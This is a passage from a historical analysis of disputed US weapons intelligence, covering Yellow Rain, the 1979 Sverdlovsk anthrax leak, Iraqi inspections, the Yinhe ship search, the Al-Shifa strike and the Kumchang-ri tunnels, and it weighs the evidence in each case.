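Watson and other defenders argued instead that the toxins had broken down during months of storage. They also pointed out that most of the samples the government laboratories tested had never been handled by Mirocha or Rosen. According to Tucker, a Navy researcher found that trichothecenes on vegetation react with the plant and disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. Decay that fast could explain why the Army found no toxins, but it makes Mirocha's result harder to explain, because he reported trichothecenes on a Cambodian leaf about four months after its collection. Decay also does little to explain the results for the Phu Bia powder. That sample was already seven months old when it reached Minnesota, and pure T-2 is stable. Meselson and Robinson knew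 of no experiment showing that T-2 would break down under the conditions in which the laboratories had stored their samples.

The blood results also became harder to explain. In 1988 Army researchers reported that T-2's main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours after they injected monkeys with the toxin. To fit the refugees' stories, it would have had to remain useful for weeks.

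The critics also changed their explanation. In 1983 they thought the toxins were real but natural. Of the 26 positive samples known by then, 23 dated from mid-February to mid-April, the end of the dry season, and the critics suspected moldy food. As negative results accumulated, they came to favor laboratory error. That change was reasonable, but laboratory error doesn't explain the seasonal pattern unless refugees handed in most of their samples at that time of year.

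Haig was wrong to call the toxins "not indigenous to the region." Canadian investigators tested a leaf from Ban Sa Tong, a Thai village where yellow spots had appeared in 1982 and nobody had become unusually ill, and found a mold that makes the toxins. They also found measurable levels of them in the blood of 5 out of 270 people in Thailand who had not reported any attack. British scientists found the toxins in Thai food crops in 1987. Watson replied that the blood came from soldiers in Bangkok, whose refrigerated food could grow toxic mold in a way that a Hmong villager's food could not. If she was right, the survey is weak evidence about villagers, but it still shows that people in the region could have the toxins in their blood without exposure to a Soviet weapon.

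### The field team

The American embassy in Bangkok also had doubts about the interviews and asked Washington for a full-time investigation. A joint State and Defense Department team, with an Army chemical officer, a military doctor and a diplomat, worked in Thailand from November 1983 until at least the end of 1985. The team questioned witnesses a second time and looked for other people who had been in the same place, both of which the earlier interviewers had neglected to do.

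One Hmong man had said earlier that he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes" and watched six people die. When the team asked how he could have seen this while fighting in a distant part of the jungle, he said he had heard it from others. A woman whose earlier interview described her as a victim now said planes had flown over her village but never gassed it. Another man told of gas attacks in front of a group and denied them when an interviewer spoke to him alone. Three families from houses ten meters apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months.

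In May 1984 the team found a resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the site of most of the alleged attacks in Laos. He had commanded about 40 men there and had just led 93 people out to Thailand. He said he had never experienced a chemical attack or seen any evidence of one. That month the team cabled Washington that the issue was "whether Hmong refugees are accurate reporters of reality," not whether they were lying, and that generally they were not accurate.

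The medical findings did not support the charge either. Between December 1983 and June 1984 the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical evidence that confirmed any of them. In several cases doctors blamed smoke, blast, heat or battle fatigue.

Watson's agency answered that the attacks had largely stopped by 1983, so the team had arrived too late. This is a fair reply to the 36 new cases, but not to the re-interviews, which concerned the earlier attacks that Haig and Shultz had cited. Still, a refugee might change a true story after several years out of fear or poor memory, so one retraction means little. The account of the leader from Phu Bia is harder to discount, because he had no earlier story to retract.

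The vague dates also weaken Haig's claim that the Cambodian reports matched military operations. The team thought that the Hmong dated events by season rather than by calendar day. If the Cambodian dates were equally vague, analysts could have found a military operation to fit almost any of them.

In January 1981, a US Air Force pilot re-interviewed the Lao pilot who had described firing poison-smoke rockets and who had seemed a much better witness than the refugees. The interviewer thought gas very unlikely and suspected that the rocket was a flechette round, which scatters small metal darts. That would explain why it burst in the air, but not why a doctor examined the Lao pilot after his flights. Haig's report, published more than a year later, included the Lao pilot's account but left out this second interview.

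Vietnamese prisoners and defectors could also have confirmed the charge. Merle Pribbenow, a CIA officer in the region from 1981 to 1983, later wrote that he and his colleagues had debriefed hundreds of them. Some had fought in battles where their opponents claimed to have suffered chemical attacks, but none of those debriefed knew of any such weapons. No one recovered a chemical shell or rocket either, although refugees brought out many samples of the supposed poison.

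In November 1985 the field team reported that the information from Laos "remains too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government never published that judgment, which became known when Meselson and others used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the telegrams.

### What bees cannot explain

H. Bruno Schiefer, a veterinary pathologist at the University of Saskatchewan, made one of the better arguments for the allegations. He accepted that some refugees exaggerated and others repeated propaganda. But he argued that reports kept arriving from widely separated places, and that they described people, animals and plants sickening together, which no known disease of the region could cause. Schiefer was right that no single disease fits, but a village in a war zone can suffer from dysentery, shrapnel, smoke and sick livestock, and frightened people may blame them all on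 one cause. His argument also depends on the reports being largely independent, which the field team had given good reason to doubt.

*Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007) is the main catalog of evidence that bee droppings do not explain. Rebecca Katz, a public health researcher and State Department consultant, had obtained 8,529 pages of declassified documents. Working with Burton Singer, her adviser at Princeton, she counted 766 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1985. Only 57% of the reports that gave a color described yellow material. The share was almost 70% in Laos, 48% in Cambodia and 20% in Afghanistan. A quarter of all the alleged attacks involved mines, artillery, grenades or poisoned food and water rather than aircraft. Another 69 were in Afghanistan, where nobody has reported mass bee flights.

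Bees clearly do not explain the reports of other colors and of injuries. Meselson and Robinson suggested that smoke markers, phosphorus, explosives and tear gas, all in use at the time, could account for them. This is plausible, though nobody has matched these causes to many particular incidents.

The Scientific American letter argued that if the yellow material was harmless, a toxin attack would have required some other substance to fall on villages in lethal amounts without anyone noticing or collecting it. Meselson and Robinson compared the toxin with phosgene, a poison gas about as toxic when inhaled, and estimated that an attacker would need roughly 7 to 70 grams per square meter to injure or kill 30% of the people in the target area. For a village of one hectare, that comes to between 70 and 700 kilograms.

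The Afghan charge has held up worst, although the bee explanation does not apply to it. After Shultz's claim about a contaminated Soviet gas mask, little more evidence became public. The field team spent two weeks in Pakistan in October 1985 and could not reach a scientifically sound conclusion. In 1991 Robert Gates, the nominee for CIA director, told the Senate, without elaborating, that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false."

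Someone may have used a different chemical in Laos or Cambodia. A declassified Pentagon memo from 1969 lists four incidents in which communist forces in Vietnam seem to have used an unidentified incapacitating agent against American troops. Tucker wondered whether a similar agent had killed old people and small children among the Hmong. Meselson and Robinson themselves make an exception for riot-control agents. But the use of an unknown tear gas would not confirm Haig and Shultz's accusation that the Soviet Union had supplied a toxin weapon.

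Evidence from the Soviet side is thin. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons organization Biopreparat, told Tucker that he could not imagine large-scale production of mold toxins without his knowledge, but he admitted that parts of the weapons program were closed to him.

### The Hmong response

In 2012 the American public radio program *Radiolab* interviewed Eng Yang, a Hmong man who described himself as a survivor of yellow rain. His niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang, interpreted. The hosts told him that scientists had shown that yellow rain was bee droppings, and pressed him on whether he had seen a plane release it. His niece became distressed, and many listeners were furious after the broadcast.

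Hillmer and Yang (2017), in *Ignorance as Bias*, argue that the program failed in its science as well as its manners. Its producers knew of Katz's work and had spoken to Singer, but left both out. They also did not translate Eng Yang's remark that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee dung looked like. Hillmer and Yang say they are agnostic about whether yellow rain was a weapon and want more research.

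Yang's remark should be taken seriously because he was there and his beekeeping expertise is relevant. However, when Meselson's group and the field team showed bee droppings to Hmong who said they had witnessed attacks, several identified the droppings as the poison. Hillmer and Yang are therefore wrong that the bee researchers never tested whether people could confuse droppings with poison. But the test was informal, and it does not show that every Hmong witness was confused. Even if the yellow spots were harmless, the Hmong had lost relatives during a real military campaign, and *Radiolab*'s hosts sounded as if they were disputing that too.

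### Katz and Singer's scores

Katz and Singer concluded that lethal chemical or toxin weapons had been used in all three countries, though they could not say which weapons, why or by whom. They used a scoring method that they had tried out on a Soviet anthrax outbreak, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television drama *Law & Order*.

They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks and scored each from 1 to 3 for freedom from distortion and from 1 to 4 for freedom from deception or bad reasoning. They added the two scores to rate the block's reliability as high (6 or 7), medium (4 or 5) or low (2 or 3). They then judged whether the block gave strong, medium, weak or no support to each of three explanations, and used a grid to convert the two judgments into points. Strong, medium and weak support earned 10, 8 and 4 points respectively if the block's reliability was high, 8, 6 and 2 if it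 was medium, and 4, 2 and 0 if it was low.

Two blocks, on the conduct of the investigation and the sampling methods, supported nothing by themselves. Katz and Singer split the intelligence reports into two entries, which leaves 11. Applying their grid to their ratings gives these points:

| Evidence | Reliability | Attack | Natural causes | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin tests | High | 8 | 8 | 8 |
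| Medical records | Medium | 8 | 2 | – |
| Attack data | Medium | 8 | – | – |
| Autopsies | High | 8 | 8 | – |
| Human intelligence | Low | 4 | – | 0 |
| Intercepts and imagery | High | 10 | – | 4 |
| Evidence of a Soviet link | Medium | 8 | – | – |
| Similarities between countries | Medium | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Published reports | Medium | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Hmong interviews | Medium | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Investigator interviews | Medium | 8 | 6 | – |
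| **Average** | | **7.64** | **5.42** | **3** |

A dash means no support, and the averages leave those entries out.

Katz and Singer thought that the toxin test results fitted all three explanations equally well. Under the odds rule, such results should change nothing, but this method gives each explanation 8 points for them. Those points are not why the attack hypothesis wins, because its lead grows when the toxin tests are left out. The averages then become 7.6 for attack, 5 for natural causes and 2 for fabrication. Counting each dash as zero would widen the lead further, to 7.64 against 3.45 and 1.64.

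The attack explanation leads because of the ratings, some of which are hard to defend. The "attack data" are mostly details of what people claimed had happened. Katz and Singer rated them as strong support for an attack and no support for the alternatives, but rumor and misunderstanding would also produce claims with places and dates. The Hmong interviews, the attack data and the similarities between countries all rely heavily on the same refugees' stories, yet Katz and Singer counted each separately. They also gave the toxin tests a high reliability rating even though other laboratories had failed to repeat the results.

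The method also splits up the critics' explanation, which was that bees and disease were natural and that people had mistakenly connected the two. Katz and Singer put bees and disease under "natural causes" and confusion under "fabrication." Combining the two categories, and using the better score wherever either applies, gives an explanation that covers nine entries instead of seven and does at least as well as natural causes on every one. Its average still falls from 5.42 to 4.67, because the extra entries have low scores.

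Katz and Singer published their ratings so that others could check them, and warned that an analyst's bias could greatly affect the result. They also corrected Haig's claim that refugee reports always agreed with other intelligence, finding that they agreed a little more than 60% of the time between 1979 and 1982. Singer complained in 2014 that Meselson had never published a refutation of their work. The ratings clearly record what two informed people found persuasive, but they do not measure how probable an attack was.

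### The dispute over the controls

Katz and Singer also wrote that every control sample in the government's investigation had tested negative. Mirocha, Pawlosky and colleagues (1983), with Watson among the co-authors, had reported toxins only in samples from alleged attacks. If controls never tested positive, a positive blood test would be strong evidence. But Meselson and Robinson cite an internal April 1987 report from the Army's medical intelligence center that lists positive results from Mirocha's laboratory for 24 of 146 controls.

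The number 146 also appears in Katz and Singer's paper, but there it refers to a different group of people, the alleged victims, 26 of whom tested positive.

The two accounts may also count positives differently. The 1987 report counts anyone with T-2 or its breakdown product HT-2 in a single sample. Katz and Singer describe stricter Army criteria, which required both substances in multiple specimens. A positive blood sample also needed support from a positive urine sample or a credible intelligence report of an attack. Controls had no attack to report, so they would have been less likely than alleged victims to meet these criteria. If this is why all the controls were counted as negative, the criteria helped produce the difference that the tests were supposed to detect. Katz and Singer do not say whether this happened, and they do not discuss the 24 cases.

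In the 1987 count, 40 of 142 alleged victims (28%) tested positive, compared with 16% of controls. Even if every alleged victim had encountered the toxin, a positive test would multiply the odds of exposure by only about 1.7. The gap was wider in 1981 and 1982, when 24 of 59 alleged victims (41%) and 4 of 18 controls (22%) tested positive, but with so few controls that difference could easily be due to chance. In 1984 and 1985, when the Army collected most of its controls, 18% of alleged victims and 16% of controls tested positive.

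The 1987 figures also show a more serious problem with the tests. The laboratory sometimes analyzed two portions of the same blood or urine sample, and whenever one portion was positive, the other was negative. The official who compiled the figures found this illogical but still trusted Mirocha's work. He concluded that the results could not serve as evidence of toxin warfare but did not disprove it.

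Meselson and Robinson are somewhat cautious about the 1987 report and say that only an audit of the original records could show whether it is right. They add that the Army may never have told Mirocha which of his positive samples were controls. Laboratories cannot repeat the tests because, according to Katz and Singer, the samples no longer exist.

### The American position since 1984

In 1984, while its field team was reporting doubts, the Reagan administration included the charge in the president's first report to Congress on Soviet violations of arms control agreements. It repeated the charge in later reports, including the one for 1987. In 1994 three scientists at the Army's chemical research center in Maryland called the affair "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation." Crocker and Watson still stood by the charge against Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union when Tucker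 interviewed them in 1996 and 2000.

Tucker wrote in 2001 that the United States had apparently dropped the Afghan part of the accusation but had not withdrawn the rest. Distillations reported in April 2018 that the United States still had not retracted the original charge.

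## Missed programs and mistaken alarms, 1979 to 1999

While American officials were defending the Yellow Rain charge, they also correctly accused the Soviet Union of hiding the cause of an anthrax outbreak. Matthew Meselson, who did more than anyone to discredit the Yellow Rain evidence, thought for over a decade that the Soviet explanation of the outbreak might be true.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

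Anthrax mostly kills grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores, the bacterium's dormant form. In April and May 1979, an outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people east of the Ural Mountains. Soviet journals reported the following year that livestock south of the city had caught the disease and people had eaten the meat.

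American analysts suspected Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. They re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring and, according to the National Security Archive, found possible signs of a serious accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. A government might use both in any anthrax outbreak, but bad meat would not explain why they were around a laboratory.

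The CIA asked Meselson for help. A doctor who had since emigrated from Sverdlovsk to Israel believed that the victims had inhaled the spores, though he had treated none of them. Meselson recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that the timing of the cases made him take the meat story seriously. According to textbooks, people fell ill five to seven days after exposure, yet new cases had appeared for six weeks. Bad meat kept in a family's refrigerator could explain the later cases better than a cloud of spores that quickly blew past.

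The argument was reasonable, but the textbook figure was wrong. In experiments published in the 1950s and 1960s, monkeys that inhaled spores fell ill from 2 to about 90 days later. A single cloud could therefore have caused six weeks of cases, and the timing was much weaker evidence for contaminated meat than Meselson thought.

He also noticed that four villages with sick livestock lay in a straight line, and thought a highway might explain it. A steady wind could have produced the same line. International archives keep the wind reports that airports make every three hours, so comparing those reports with the line of villages might have shifted the odds as early as 1980. The comparison would not have settled the matter, because nobody outside the Soviet Union knew where the human victims had been.

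Meselson concluded that someone had to go there, but Soviet officials put him off for years. In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin. Meselson called their account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks," according to Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*. Critics called him a Soviet apologist. He has since said that he was only passing on what the Russians told him and should have made that clearer, but calling the account plausible went somewhat further than that.

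The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* mentions the discredited Yellow Rain charge alongside some American scientists' readiness to believe Moscow. Yellow Rain cannot explain Meselson's first view of Sverdlovsk, because he wrote his memo on it in April 1980, seventeen months before Haig made the charge in Berlin. But by 1988 he had spent years finding errors in his government's evidence for Yellow Rain, and that very likely made him slower to accept its word on anthrax.

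### The map and the wind

Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, with a team that included his wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the Russian government had a list of 68 dead, which it was using to compensate their families. Guillemin's interviewers went from door to door asking where each victim had spent the day in early April.

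In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues mapped 66 patients, including some survivors, whose homes and workplaces they could establish. During the day, 57 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three others lived in the strip. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

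Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training at an army base just south of the compound. The training began on Monday, April 2, and they went home every evening. April 2 was the only day between the start of the training and the first recorded illness when the wind blew along the strip. For the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the airport's reports showed a wind from that direction.

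This evidence separated the two explanations, which the timing of the cases had not done. Tainted meat might have sickened people in one neighborhood, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the victims, the reservists and the villages were all downwind of a germ laboratory on the same day. Autopsy notes that Russian pathologists had kept also pointed to inhalation.

### The Soviet germ-weapons program

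The map showed where the spores had come from but not why the laboratory had them. According to Wade, American intelligence had thought that about 10 kilograms escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated the amount from deaths at a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometers downwind, where about 2% of the workers had died. If people are about as susceptible as the monkeys in the largest study, each worker inhaled roughly nine spores, which implies that only a few milligrams escaped. If people are less susceptible, the estimate rises to nearly a gram. Either way, the American figure was at least 10,000 times too high.

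The amount matters because the Biological Weapons Convention permits research on defenses. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a better vaccine, and Wade accepted that a gram could conceivably have escaped from a large research experiment. But he asked why, in that case, the Soviet Union had tried so hard to deceive everyone.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government secretly built up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Together with the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons. The United States had suspected a violation for a decade, but Western governments began to grasp the program's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

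In May 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause." Ken Alibek of Biopreparat told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. At the time of the broadcast, Western inspectors had still not been able to visit the military site. Some Russian officials have continued to blame the outbreak on tainted meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World*.

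Meselson suspects that the staff of Compound 19 started the lie and told it to Moscow first. If so, some of the officials who denied the accident early on may have believed what they said. A sincere denial is weak evidence of innocence when the people who know the truth have reason to hide it from their own government.

### What inspectors found in Iraq in 1991

As of November 1990, American analysts had seen no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and judged that the country would probably have no bomb until the late 1990s. UN inspectors began work in Iraq in May 1991, after the United States and its allies had driven it out of Kuwait that February. The inspectors found a program that went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization," in words quoted by the *Case Study* of the WMD Commission, a panel that the US president appointed to examine the later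 errors about Iraq.

The analysts had some of the evidence in their photographs, which showed large saucer-shaped objects that they could not identify. In June 1991, an informant helped inspectors recognize the objects as parts of calutrons, machines that use powerful magnets to enrich uranium (Tucker 1996, *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*). Most experts had nearly forgotten the method. Iraqi officials said that the calutrons were scientific instruments and that the enrichment plant at Tarmiya tested electrical transformers.

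The Iraqis usually admitted only what inspectors could already prove, a pattern that became known as "cheat and retreat." They said ten scientists had worked on germ weapons. Inspectors noticed that the list included senior officials and technicians but hardly any middle managers, and they eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

Iraq said that Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert, made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Fermenters can be used for either civilian products or weapons, so the tanks alone could not show whether this was true. But the plant's spray drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and about the right size to float in the air and lodge deep in the lungs. A pesticide maker would have had little use for such a fine powder, so the drier was much better evidence than the tanks. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had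 intended the plant for germ weapons, and the inspectors blew it up in June 1996.

By then, Tucker wrote, Iraq's declarations had come to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because officials adjusted them to match what they thought the inspectors knew. An Iraqi denial no longer carried much information, since Iraq would have issued it whether or not it had anything left to hide. The surprise of 1991 still strongly influenced American analysts, including those who assessed Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

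### The search of the Yinhe, 1993

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemicals for poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a leading China analyst at the State Department, recalled in an oral history that he and his colleagues thought the information was "solid gold" (van Heijst, 2018, *Spy vs Spy*). The news went to the White House, where Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, was ready to stop the ship at sea.

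American officials had grounds for suspicion, including evidence of other Chinese arms sales to Iran and reports of Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan. But some of Tkacik's colleagues wondered whether China was setting them up. The CIA also worried that if diplomats complained too soon, China would get rid of the cargo. The Americans decided to assume that Beijing might not know what a Chinese company was shipping. They first asked whether Chinese law would forbid such a sale, and named the ship only after the Foreign Ministry said it would.

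Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest, according to Tkacik. This showed that a container was going to Iran, which nobody disputed, but not what was inside. The officers could not open the doors because the containers stood too close together in the hold.

China publicly denied the charge in August, and President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to visiting American congressmen. The Independent reported that China also offered to have the cargo checked in Dubai. American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks while diplomats looked for a port that would take it. Saudi Arabia agreed to lead a search at Dammam, with Chinese and American officials present. Tkacik recalled that about 23 CIA people came. They went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. The teams then searched the rest of the cargo, some 600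 containers, and found neither of the two chemicals the United States had named.

The State Department admitted in early September that there were no chemicals on the Chinese ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, the department's spokesman called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologize, and said the original information came from "a number of credible sources." Some officials privately insisted that the chemicals had been aboard when the ship left China and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them. One said he didn't "give a good goddamn whether it was on the ship or not," because what mattered was that other countries saw the United States act.

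Washington had claimed that the ship carried at least 24 containers of the chemicals, according to the Roanoke Times. The crew might have unloaded a small cargo unseen, but removing that many containers from a tightly packed ship would have been difficult, and American military attachés had watched it throughout a twelve-hour stop in Jakarta. Tkacik offered two other explanations, that China had planted the story or that a container had missed the ship by bad luck, and said the Americans never found out which was true.

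China demanded a public apology and about $13 million in damages. It also used the error to dispute a separate American charge that it had sold missile parts to Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that Chinese officials and journalists deliberately described both accusations in the same words. The mistake about the cargo did not show that the missile intelligence was wrong, especially if that intelligence came from other sources, but it gave China some reason to ask for better evidence the next time. Tkacik said that the Chinese kept citing the Yinhe for years whenever Americans raised intelligence about weapons sales.

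### The bombing of Al-Shifa, 1998

On August 7, 1998, terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. On August 20, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden's network and "was involved in the production of materials for chemical weapons" (Karon, 2000, *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*).

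The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA operative had taken outside the factory. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. They released very little else. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that the operative had supposedly collected the soil two months before the attack and that a laboratory had analyzed it a month later.

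Even a perfect test would have left the argument incomplete. The soil came from outside the factory, so the chemical might have come from somewhere else, and the United States published no results from control samples taken nearby. Officials also said EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a political outlet strongly opposed to the strike, relayed a *New York Times* report that the international body overseeing the chemical weapons treaty disagreed. If the chemical had such a use, finding it was weaker evidence of a weapon.

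The factory undoubtedly made medicines. The encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory* reports that Germany's ambassador, Werner Daum, told his government on the day of the attack that the factory "mainly produced human medicines." It could still have had a secret sideline, and its owner, Salah Idris, hired investigators to look for one. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that Kroll Associates, a security firm, found no evidence of secret activity and no more security than at any chemical plant. A chemist, Thomas Tullius, found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the site. Both worked for the owner's side and examined the site after missiles had wrecked it, so their findings count against the charge but do not disprove it.

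Sudan asked the UN Security Council to investigate. The United States opposed this and refused to let an independent laboratory test its soil sample. Human Rights Watch criticized the secrecy but thought an international inquiry was justified, partly because opposition groups had for years accused Sudan of making or storing chemical weapons elsewhere. Sudan had not joined the chemical weapons treaty, so the treaty's inspectors had no right to enter the country.

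Sudan risked less by inviting inspectors to a ruined factory than it would have with a working one. But the American refusal is hard to defend. Officials could have protected the operative's identity and still given part of the soil to another laboratory, as the Army had shared the Phu Bia powder with Porton Down during the Yellow Rain investigation.

Former president Jimmy Carter called for an independent investigation that September. He said that Sudan deserved condemnation if it was guilty and that otherwise "we should admit our error" (his statement appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Doubts Cast in US Over Alleged Sudan CW-Precursor Factory*, 1998). The administration neither arranged an independent investigation nor admitted an error. It still stood by the soil sample in February 1999, and Idris sued the US government in 2000. The public evidence gives little reason to believe the charge,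 but no neutral body ever examined both the sample and the site.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri, 1998 to 2000

The shock of Iraq made inspectors more effective in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a retired CIA analyst's account, describes how the agency had been "stunned" by what it saw in Iraq and had begun to look harder for hidden work. Its samples from the Yongbyon nuclear center did not match North Korea's figures. American satellite images showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites, and North Korea refused to let inspectors into them.

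American analysts had also become more certain, for less obvious reasons. Until 1991 they wrote that the Yongbyon reactor might serve civilian or military purposes. That December they began to refer to a nuclear weapons program as a fact. Froscher found no new technical evidence in the declassified papers to explain the change, and he suggests that assumptions about North Korea and the wider world had shifted. The discoveries in Iraq a few months earlier probably played some part.

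North Korea's construction of a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel did not by itself prove that it wanted a bomb, though many argued that it did. The fuel in its reactor corrodes in ordinary storage ponds, so even a civilian operator would eventually have needed to process it.

In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its work at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and new reactors. IAEA inspectors watched the site, so American intelligence began looking for secret work elsewhere. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had already predicted that North Korea would "continue its nuclear weapons program despite any agreement it signs to the contrary." In 1998 the DIA concluded that a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers away, was the replacement for Yongbyon.

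Satellites had shown workers digging tunnels and pouring concrete. Charles Pritchard, a former Army intelligence official who helped negotiate with North Korea, said the DIA decided early that there was "no other explanation." His account appears in Arms Control Wonk's *David Sanger* (2005), which quotes the journalist Daniel Sneider. A former senior analyst told Sneider that other agencies didn't know what the site was but had no better explanation. The lack of a better explanation is a poor reason to accept one, because the true explanation may not have occurred to anybody.

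The *New York Times* reported the suspicion in August 1998. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, a South Korean opposition lawmaker then announced that the site would eventually supply plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year, and cited its dam and electric wiring as proof. Quinones, a former State Department official who had visited the country often, responded more usefully in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He pointed out that North Korea put all kinds of facilities underground, and he urged Washington to inspect this one before reaching a conclusion.

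North Korea at first would not grant access on terms the Americans could accept. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, its officials said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to show them. Later they said the site was related to national security. The changing story looked suspicious, but a government would also have lied to protect an ordinary military bunker. In March 1999 North Korea agreed to a visit without the cash payment. The United States offered help with growing potatoes and gave 400,000 tons of food that spring. American officials called the food purely humanitarian, although Froscher describes it as given in exchange for access.

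Fourteen Americans spent much of three days at the site in May. They measured and filmed the underground areas, crossed them several times by routes they chose, and saw no sign that their hosts were hiding any part of the complex. Most of the tunnels were bare rock, and nothing suggested that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present," in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The technical experts found its size and layout unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, though it could have held one after major changes.

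The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reported that skeptics noted satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the visit. Trucks could have carried away loose equipment but not changed the shape of the tunnels. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said nobody could have pulled the wool over American eyes "when there wasn't any wool." The Americans had secured the right to return, and when they did in May 2000, they found the tunnels still empty. Pritchard said another review in 2003 confirmed the conclusion. Nobody has publicly established what the tunnels were for.

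The North Korean news agency said the visit had put the United States in "an embarrassing position." Froscher agrees that it embarrassed the intelligence agencies, and concludes that analysts who firmly believe in a hidden program are likely to think they have found one. The DIA was wrong about Kumchang-ri, but it was right that North Korea would go on seeking nuclear weapons. By the late 1990s North Korea seems to have been acquiring equipment from Pakistan to enrich uranium, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

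### Access and force

| Case | Evidence for the charge | Check | Result | What the United States said afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe | Intelligence reports and a manifest entry | Joint search of the cargo, 1993 | No chemicals | "Unfortunate," with no apology |
| Al-Shifa | Chiefly one soil sample | No neutral inspection | Still disputed | Stood by the charge |
| Kumchang-ri | Chiefly satellite images | Visits in 1999 and 2000 | Empty tunnels | No violation; thanked North Korea for cooperating |

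Inspection settled the charges against the Yinhe and Kumchang-ri quickly once it began. The search of the ship ended about a month after China went public. Kumchang-ri took nine months from the newspaper story to the visit, but almost all of that time was spent bargaining. In both cases the accuser had named a specific object and its location, so both sides knew what finding would settle the charge. A few officials still suspected that someone had moved the evidence, but they had to explain how anyone could have removed it from a ship under surveillance or from tunnels that had never held a reactor.

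At Al-Shifa, the missiles destroyed the best evidence on either side. The strike also gave the administration a strong reason not to reopen the question, since a negative result would have forced it to admit bombing a medicine factory by mistake. Officials may have feared that demanding an inspection would warn bin Laden's network or give Sudan time to clean up the site. The CIA had the same worry about China in 1993, but the United States still chose to search the ship. China and North Korea probably got inspections partly because attacking them would have been far more dangerous.

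Access does not always bring a quick answer. Iraq had to accept inspectors after losing a war, but the inspectors needed years to uncover its germ-weapons program. Outsiders waited thirteen years for access to Sverdlovsk but could still work out what had happened, because families remembered where the dead had been and the airport had kept wind records.

Inspection did not remove the resentment either. China felt that the Americans had bullied it in public for weeks, and an expression of regret for the "inconvenience" did little to ease that resentment. North Korea fared better, gaining food and a propaganda victory. Sudan got no inspection. The UN's *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998) records that Sudan sent the UN a 44-page American study of the allegations.

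After the search of the Yinhe, former CIA director Robert Gates worried that the embarrassment would make everyone "super-cautious" about acting on intelligence. The United States showed little sign of such caution five years later, when it bombed Al-Shifa in the same month that the DIA's certainty about Kumchang-ri became front-page news.

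## The intelligence case against Iraq, 1998 to 2002

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, after Saddam Hussein stopped them from doing their work. For almost four years, American analysts had to judge his weapons programs from outside the country. In October 2002 they told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. All three claims were wrong. The analysts were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

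### From hypothesis to presumption

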